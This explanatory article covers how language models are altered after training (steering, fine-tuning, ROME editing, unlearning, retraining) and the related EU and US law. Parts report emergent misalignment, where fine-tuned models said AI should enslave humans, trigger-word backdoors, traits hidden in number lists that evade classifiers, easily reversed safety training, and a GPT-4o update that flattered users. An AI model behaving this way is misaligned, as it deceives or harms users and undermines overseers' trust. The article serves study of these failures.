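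Stored memory lets a system improve while its model stays fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a system that turns each finished task into short, plain-language rules, based either on whether the task succeeded or on a later correction. When a similar request arrives, the system retrieves the relevant rules for the model to read. They tested it with Mistral Large and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. With both models, the versions with and without memory started at the same level. As tasks were repeated, the versions with memory improved, while the performance of those without it stayed flat.

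The three researchers work for a company that sells memory systems. The method suits repeated tasks well. It does have one advantage over any change to the weights, because a person can read a stored rule and delete it.

### Steering the activations

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In the three-neuron example of a probe, the direction for "cat" was 0.8, 0 and 0.35, and a text with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 scored 0.15. Adding half of the cat direction changes the activations to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.375 and raises the score to 0.53. The later layers then process the text as if it had more to do with cats. A developer can add more or less of the direction, or turn steering off immediately. But other parts of the model may use the first neuron for unrelated calculations, which steering would also alter.

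Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, comparing 23 methods of making two of Google's Gemma 2 models bring a chosen concept into their answers. They scored each method on how clearly the concept came through and on its effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. Their main baseline was a prompt, written by another model, that asked for the concept. No steering method brought out the concept more strongly than this prompt without causing more side effects.

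One method raised the score for the concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Turning up the strength generally increased both effects. When the team wrote its requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept often still appeared in the answers, but they became less fluent and relevant. The larger of the two models had only 9 billion weights, so the comparison may differ on the largest models.

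### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves by training the model further on a smaller set of data. It can teach the model almost anything that examples can show, such as a style, a specialist subject or a habit of refusing certain requests. It takes more computation than steering. Yang and colleagues trained most of their methods on 500 concepts, but had the resources to do full fine-tuning for only 20. LoRA, a version that needs less computation, leaves the original weights as they are and trains small extra tables of numbers. The program then adds the output of these tables to that of the original weights.

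Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They later fine-tuned these models on 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as much text, which took 17 hours on two GPUs.

Fine-tuning's low cost also makes it easy to reverse. Jain and colleagues found in 2023, as quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more training can revive them. Developers have struggled to make safety training survive more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning by someone trying to undo it. Fine-tuning on one subject can also change behaviour on others, which the next section covers.

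### Editing one fact

Model editing is the nearest thing to a software patch. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the answer.

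Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. The team concluded that neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

Each layer has a table of weights, W, that turns its neurons' activations into the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat this table as a memory. The activations that stand for the subject are a key, k, and the table's output for them, Wk, is the stored value. To store a new value, v, they replace W with

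W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols are as follows.

- W is the old table and W' is the new one.
- k is the list of activations at the last token of the subject, averaged over several texts that end with its name.
- v is the output that makes the model give the new answer. The team finds it by gradient descent, without changing any weights.
- C is a table that records how strongly each activation occurs, alone and together with others, in a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
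- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number.

To check the formula, multiply both sides by k:

W'k = Wk + (v − Wk) × ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk) = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

The new table therefore returns exactly the new value for this key. C is meant to protect other keys, as an example with two activations shows. Let W be the single row (2, 1) and k be (1, 1), so that the old output is 3, and let the new value be 5. Suppose the first activation is more active in ordinary text, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1.25. The change to W is 2 × (0.25, 1) / 1.25, or (0.4, 1.6), so the new row is (2.4, 2.6), which gives 5 for k.

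The edit mostly changed the weight that ordinary text uses less. The key (4, −1) still gives 7, but (1, 0) now gives 2.4 instead of 2, and (0, 1) gives 2.6 instead of 1. An edit leaves another key's output unchanged only if that key's dot product with C⁻¹k is zero. In GPT-2 XL the table has 6,400 columns and 1,600 rows, so one edit can adjust about ten million weights to change a single fact.

Meng and colleagues called the method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, because every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. They also found that an edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris will not necessarily name it when asked for a landmark in Paris.

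### Why the early tests flattered the method

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on ordinary quiz questions that a model had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. When the team edited in the right answers and then asked the questions in the normal way, Meta's Llama 2 got 38.5% right on average. Scores ranged from 1.2% for the worst method to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning limited to a small part of the model.

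The researchers found the cause by changing the test one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and the newer Llama 3. The results for ROME show which step mattered most.

| Conditions of the test, each added to the last | Success |
|---|---|
| The tester supplies the correct earlier tokens, cuts the answer to the right length and counts matching tokens | 98.5% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% |
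| A second model judges whether the answer is right | 95.4% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 47.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 55.6% |

The old tests cut off each answer where the correct one would end. When allowed to continue, an edited model might keep repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" or contradict itself. Asked on which date April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model began with the edited answer, "April 1st", but then added that the day ends at noon on April 2nd. An instruction helped because it made the models more likely to stop before making such errors.

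Facts change one after another, so the team also made 1,000 edits in sequence. Average success across the six methods and three models fell to about 10%, and ROME's fell to 0.1%. The limited fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but the edited model scored only 9% on unrelated questions. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved every unrelated answer but got about 2% of the edited ones right.

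### Thousands of edits, and the facts that follow from them

Later work has made long sequences of edits much more stable. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse to how changes accumulate in the weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the worst-case total change grows in proportion to the number of edits, so it is ten times as large after 10,000 edits as after 1,000. If each edit takes some account of the earlier ones, the total grows with the logarithm of their number and rises by about 30% over the same range. Their method calculates each edit so that the result is the same as making all the edits at once, and the total then stays below a fixed limit.

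Two well-known editing methods failed in tests after 2,000 edits. With the new method, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave 91% of the edited answers after 10,000 edits, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But it gave the new answer to only 49% of reworded questions and kept its original answer to only 9% of unrelated ones. On a second set of facts, the figures were 85% and 37%. These results come from the standard tests, which are less strict than the ones that revealed the earlier methods' weaknesses. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports other editing methods that keep working through 20,000 edits, and finds that early edits can make later ones more stable.

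An edit that changes one answer is of limited use if the model's related answers do not change to match. In a database, changing one record changes the result of every query that uses it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same is true of an edited model. The researchers used ROME to teach the model GPT-J that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower, then asked which country the tallest building is in. The answer should now be France.

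After edits of this kind in an early layer, the model gave the new fact 92.5% of the time but correctly answered only 28% of the two-step questions. When the edit changed the second step instead, for instance by changing the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, the model correctly answered 4%.

The order of the layers explains part of this. To say where the tallest building is, the model first has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then look up its location in a later layer. If an edit stores the new location in an early layer, the model has already passed that layer by the time it needs the location. The researchers therefore put copies of each edit into six layers, which raised the average from 16% to 32%. But on a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed correct fell from 76% to 17%. The researchers had prompted the model to answer without writing out its reasoning, and a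 model that names the building first might do better.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, found performance gaps of up to 24% between edited facts and facts that should follow from them. Their evidence is weaker, because they tested only versions of GPT-2, which often failed on the edited facts too. Some of the rules they used to derive further facts are also doubtful, such as one that gives a husband and wife the same nationality. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gets better results by training the model on extra questions that use the new fact in several steps. This in effect combines an edit with fine-tuning, and somebody has to work out many of the consequences beforehand.

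### Does unlearning remove anything?

A company may need to remove material from a model, for instance because a court orders it to stop using a book or because the knowledge is dangerous. This is called unlearning. In the strict sense that Yoon and colleagues defend, it succeeds if nobody could tell the result from a model trained without that material. Developers can rarely achieve this exactly at scale. Many benchmarks check only whether the model fails to answer certain questions, so a model that refuses every question would pass.

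Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish knowledge that unlearning hides from knowledge it removes. They took sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining did not include those answers, so it could bring them back only if the knowledge was still in the model. The retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning, for every method tested on knowledge from pretraining.

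*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives a starker example, in which unlearning cut the accuracy of the model Yi-6B on the chosen material from 78.9% to zero, and brief retraining restored it to 78.2%. Rewording the prompts, trying known tricks and rounding the weights did not bring the knowledge back in that case, although Yoon and colleagues cite other studies in which such methods did. Unlearning may therefore be enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's website, but it offers little protection once other people can train the weights.

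O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data to try to prevent a model from learning information relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier made the final decision on some of them. The stricter version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

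The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those methods, but it did not affect the filtered models.

Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. They measured how much training on biology text it took to restore the model's knowledge of biology to the level of a model that had never lost it.

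| How the team kept biology out | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Confining biology to certain weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

The last method is a rare attempt to give a model separable parts. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only a small, reserved share of the weights, which the team afterwards set to zero. The method slowed training on other subjects by 6%. Labelling mistakes affected it less than they affected filtering, because what the model learned from unlabelled biology text also tended to end up in the reserved weights.

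Two other studies improve on plain unlearning by doing more training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) trained a fresh model to imitate one that had been through unlearning, and the fresh model picked up the wanted abilities without the ones that unlearning had hidden. *DETER* (2026) actively suppressed a subject throughout pretraining as well as filtering it, which more than doubled the model's resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone.

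Leaving material out of the training data has limits too. O'Brien's filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. The developer also has to know before training what to leave out.

### Retraining

If the developer didn't filter the data before training, the thorough remedy is to change the data and train the model again. Retraining Olmo 3 Think would take about 56 days and cost $2.75 million, and retraining the largest models would cost far more. A developer who has saved copies of the model from each stage can often restart partway through. Ai2 could change how Olmo 3 reasons or which answers it tends to give by returning to the copy saved before post-training and repeating a couple of weeks' work, but removing a book used in the first week of training would mean redoing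 almost everything.

Retraining can affect every behaviour of a model, unlike a patch, which is meant to fix a specific fault. In Ai2's mid-training runs, changing the random seed was enough to change a model's results. A retrained model will differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the fault, so the earlier test results no longer apply to it, and it may bring new legal duties.

### Weights that anyone can download

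All these methods depend on the maker still controlling the copy that people use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the file, and every customer gets the new version with the next request. But if the company has published the weights, it can only publish a better set and ask people to switch. O'Brien and colleagues open by citing a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a public model.

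Nobody can recall a model's weights from the computers of people who have copied them, and the same is true of an old version of an open-source program. But many programs can check for updates and install them, while a file of weights cannot, because it contains only numbers. The program that loads the weights could check for updates, but users choose that program and can run the model offline.

Corrections are also harder to apply to modified copies of a model. When the maintainers of an open-source library fix a fault, they publish the few lines that changed, and people who have adapted the library can usually apply those lines to their own version. Fine-tuning an open model alters the same weights that the maker's correction would alter, so anyone who has done it would normally have to download the corrected model, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again. If the correction is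 a safeguard, people who do not want it can keep the old file.

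## Why can a small change alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch?

Many of a model's behaviours depend on the same weights. When training changes a weight to improve one behaviour, it also changes the others that depend on that weight. Training corrects these side effects only if the training data cover them. This is why the temperature model, after training on a single new answer for 10 °C, gave the boiling point of water as 311 °F.

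### Two tasks and one shared weight

Suppose a model has one score for how brief its emails are and another for how blunt its medical advice is:

brevity = 2w + a

bluntness = 3w + b

Both scores use the weight w, while a and b each affect only one. At the start w is 1 and the other two are 0, so brevity is 2 and bluntness is 3. The developer likes the medical advice as it is but wants a brevity of 4, and trains on the loss (4 − brevity)². The slopes of the loss are −8 for w and −4 for a. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises w to 1.8 and a to 0.4, which makes brevity exactly 4. But it also raises bluntness from 3 to 5.4, a larger increase than the one the developer wanted in brevity.

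Someone setting the weights by hand would have raised a by 2 and left w alone. Gradient descent changes w the most because brevity is most sensitive to w, and the loss doesn't include bluntness. How far a small step on one behaviour moves another depends on the two behaviours' sensitivities to each weight, multiplied together and added up over all the weights. Here only w contributes, so the sum is 2 × 3 = 6. If the sum were zero, bluntness would not have changed. In a large model the sum has billions of terms, and nobody has a complete list of behaviours to calculate it for.

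Catastrophic forgetting happens in the same way. The usual remedy is to mix old material in with the new, but this protects only the behaviours that somebody thought to include. If the developer adds examples with a bluntness of 3 and uses a smaller step size, training settles near w = 1.29, a = 1.43 and b = −0.86, and both scores are right.

### Training on insecure code

The best-known side effect of this kind became public in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged 20%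 of the answers to be misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. In some answers the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. The team called this effect emergent misalignment.

The team trained other models for comparison, and none showed similar misalignment:

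- One learned from secure code.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class.

The teaching version is the most informative because the model learned to write the same code and only the requests differed. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the effect on their own, and Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the answers seem to show. The training also hadn't simply removed the model's safety habits, since the model usually still refused openly harmful requests.

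Other researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. The effect can be easy to miss because it can depend on the prompt. Misaligned answers were more common when the questions were formatted like the training data, such as when the model had to answer in Python code. A team can also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appears in the prompt.

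A standard test of ability would not have detected it either. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the same insecure code and found no statistically detectable loss on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The models' alignment, which a judge model scored from 0 to 100, fell sharply.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
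|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Even the secure code lowered the scores of both Qwen models, though nothing in it was harmful.

### Did training select a villain?

Shared weights explain why side effects happen, but not why training a model on insecure code should lead it to say it wants to rule the world. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers an answer based on features found with a sparse autoencoder. One feature became much more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this feature's direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from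 those of the model trained on insecure code removed almost all the misalignment, though this worked less well on a model trained to give bad legal information. Other features become less active in misaligned models, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation for such findings. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters because it has to predict what they will say. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

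Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into code unasked. Each example of such code divides the odds by ten, so three examples make them even. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would write it equally often and the odds would not change. This fits the result of the teaching version. Developers now reword training requests for the same reason, so that an unwanted answer looks like obedience. The account also fits the case of a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

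Later tests support part of this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) picked about 30 suspicious features in each of four open models. Strengthening these features one at a time caused misalignment in a fifth of cases, while strengthening randomly chosen features almost never did. Strengthening one feature in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

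But misaligned models differ in whether they describe themselves as harmful, so asking a model whether it is misaligned is an unreliable test. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) gave fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one, and asked which they resembled. Versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful AI at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet in ten tries per question, the insecure-code version gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, and the security and legal versions did so for more than 90%.

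Costa and Vicente think the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had GPT-4o fill in a moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 people. It chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers.

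Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. OpenAI trained its misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and the misaligned share of its answers to the test questions fell to zero. But misbehaviour can depend on a trigger word or a format, so the model may still misbehave on prompts the test didn't include.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In the insecure-code experiments, a careful reader could have spotted the flaws in the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports side effects from data that showed no visible sign of them. The researchers told a small OpenAI model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When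 asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The team called this effect subliminal learning.

Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. The team used a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code as the teacher and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the comparison models. Students also picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, reports that neither AI classifiers nor people reading the data could reliably find the hidden trait.

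The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting point. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but generally had no such effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

The brevity model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the version after training, with a brevity of 4 and a bluntness of 5.4, and the student is a copy of the original. The student trains only to match the teacher's bluntness. One step of size 0.05 raises w to 1.72 and b to 0.24, which gives the student a bluntness of exactly 5.4. The step also raises the student's brevity from 2 to 3.44, most of the way to the teacher's 4, although none of the training examples were about brevity. In a real network the multipliers 2 and 3 would themselves be weights, and a different random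 start would have given them different values. With −2 in place of 2, the same training would have lowered brevity by 1.44. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, in a single small step, a student that imitates a teacher from the same start almost always moves towards whatever the teacher was trained to do, whatever data is used for the imitation.

The theorem does not predict how large the effect will be in practice, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. In their experiments with open models, it was strongest when LoRA's extra tables were of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with the prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time with no prompt. OpenAI does not publish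 how its fine-tuning service works, so these results may not carry over to its models, where the effect was more consistent. Costa and Vicente describe that service as changing all the weights, and if they are right, LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

In either case, the risk is greatest when a company trains a new version of its own model on text from an older one, as companies often do. Olmo 3 learned partly from text that OpenAI's models wrote, but it did not share their starting weights, so it is unlikely to have picked up hidden traits this way. It could still have copied habits visible in the text.

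### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

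The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small shift in the balance between the main signal and users' scores can change which answer is rated higher. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one earns 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer does, by 7.2 to 6.8.

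The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured flattery, although the company's Model Spec discourages it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

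By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for flattery and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when other test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

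### Goblins

A more recent case took OpenAI months to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The increase seemed harmless, but the word became still more common with GPT-5.4. Investigators then noticed that two-thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

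OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's answers probably then went into the examples for later training, which would have reinforced the habit.

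In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress it.

### Finding the change responsible

When a change to a program breaks something that used to work, programmers call the fault a regression. Conventional programs have shared parts too. If invoices and birthday reminders use the same function for dates, a repair made for one can break the other. But programmers can search the source code to find most of the places that use the function, and they can rerun the tests for all of them.

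Software engineers also keep a record of every change. If a program worked 1,000 changes ago and fails now, an engineer can test the version halfway between to see which half of the changes introduced the fault, then search that half the same way. About ten tests are enough to find the change responsible, and a common tool, git bisect, automates the search. The engineer can then often undo that one change and keep the other 999. By contrast, when OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it lost the whole update, including any parts that had worked.

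Developers can search a model's history in a similar way, by testing copies of the weights saved during training. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten steps and found that the versions trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge in alignment after about 40 steps. This shows when a behaviour appeared, but each step changes a vast number of weights, so developers have no short list of edits to read. They can also add the ingredients of an update one by one and retrain. With ten ingredients, halving the list each time would take about four training runs. The runs are expensive, though, and chance differences between them can make the result unclear. In a case like GPT-4o's, where several ingredients had contributed, the search would identify only the one whose addition made the change appear.

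Researchers have begun to build tools for looking inside the model instead. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026), the full paper behind OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, describes a method called model diffing, which compares the activity of features before and after fine-tuning. The name comes from the programmer's "diff", which lists every line that changed between two versions of a program. Model diffing is less complete because it covers only what the autoencoder captures. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a feature had changed and how strongly it could produce misalignment, so the biggest differences do not identify the cause.

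They also tried to trace the harmful features to their origin. The makers of the four models have not published the pretraining data, so the team searched a million documents from an open collection of web text for those that activated the features most. The team found recurring stories about villains, domination and what they call "harmful agency". An engineer can check whether a change caused a fault by putting the change back and seeing if the fault returns. The team tried the equivalent by fine-tuning models on the documents, but this did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did, so the effect must depend on the form or wording of the text as well as its subject matter.

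## How do laws classify AI systems and changes to them?

Regulators and courts must decide which programs count as AI, whether a retrained system needs approval again, and who pays if it causes harm. European and American lawmakers have answered these questions separately and for different purposes, so an updated model can count as the old model under one rule and a new system under another.

### What counts as an AI system

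The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on the makers and users of an "AI system". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) points out that if a tool doesn't meet the Act's definition of that term, these duties do not apply, and neither do the fines, which reach 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses.

Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, provided they can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The system doesn't have to adapt after release, so a chatbot with fixed weights qualifies.

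Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". This resembles the distinction between grown and built systems but is not the same, because the recital's description of AI covers both systems that learn from data and systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded by hand.

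In February 2025 the European Commission published guidance on which systems count as AI, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*. The examples in the guidelines do not sort systems by who or what set their rules.

| System | Where its rules came from | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Training | Yes |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Doctors' knowledge, encoded by people | Yes |
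| Chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula | People | No |
| Learned shortcut for simulating clouds in a weather model | Training | No |
| Forecast that tomorrow will match last week's average temperature | An average of past data | No |
| Database search for last month's customers | People | No |

The programmer's temperature converter clearly falls outside the definition. The trained one, F = 1.796C + 31.98, probably does too, although both of its weights came from training. It is a linear regression, and the Commission says that such long-established methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

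The Commission also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system uses machine learning. Under this test, one of two networks trained in the same way could be excluded because its task was easier. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to this exclusion and says in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidelines "add to the confusion". Data Protection Report found no obvious logic in the examples. The Commission is also inconsistent about search, which it lists among the techniques that make a system AI, while excluding a chess program that works by searching.

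The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The uncertainty affects simple systems far more than large language models, which the definition plainly covers. The EU left the definition unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, as shown by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition does not depend on whether the makers can predict, read or repair the system, so a small expert system would still count as AI even though engineers could do all three.

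### Changes that the maker planned

The Act's rules on changes depend much more on what the maker foresaw. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the maker did not foresee or plan for in this assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the law treats the system as new and requires another assessment.

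Recital 128 makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that result from this learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and the assessment covered them. A small unplanned change may therefore require a new assessment even though a large one that was planned and assessed beforehand does not.

The maker of a trained model can plan to retrain it every month on the same kind of data, and can set limits on its test results, but can't list everything the retraining will alter. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, works through the resulting difficulties. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have a stake in the rules, are among the members that supported or advised on the series.)

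One of CERRE's examples is a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications, its relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Or the personnel department might lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or weights. CERRE finds no clear answer for these cases, because much depends on which changes the provider anticipated in the first assessment. Providers therefore have to decide how broadly to write that assessment, since a broad one can spare them or their customers another assessment later.

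In another example, a hospital uses two AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and the other uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor retrains its system under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was set up for the old risk scores, so it may now work less well although it hasn't changed. The law examines changes to each product separately, while any harm here would come from the connection between the two.

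Regulators have little experience applying these rules to AI. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements to late 2027 or 2028, and the Commission still has to issue its guidance on substantial modification.

The United States already has a similar procedure for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve changes to a device in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

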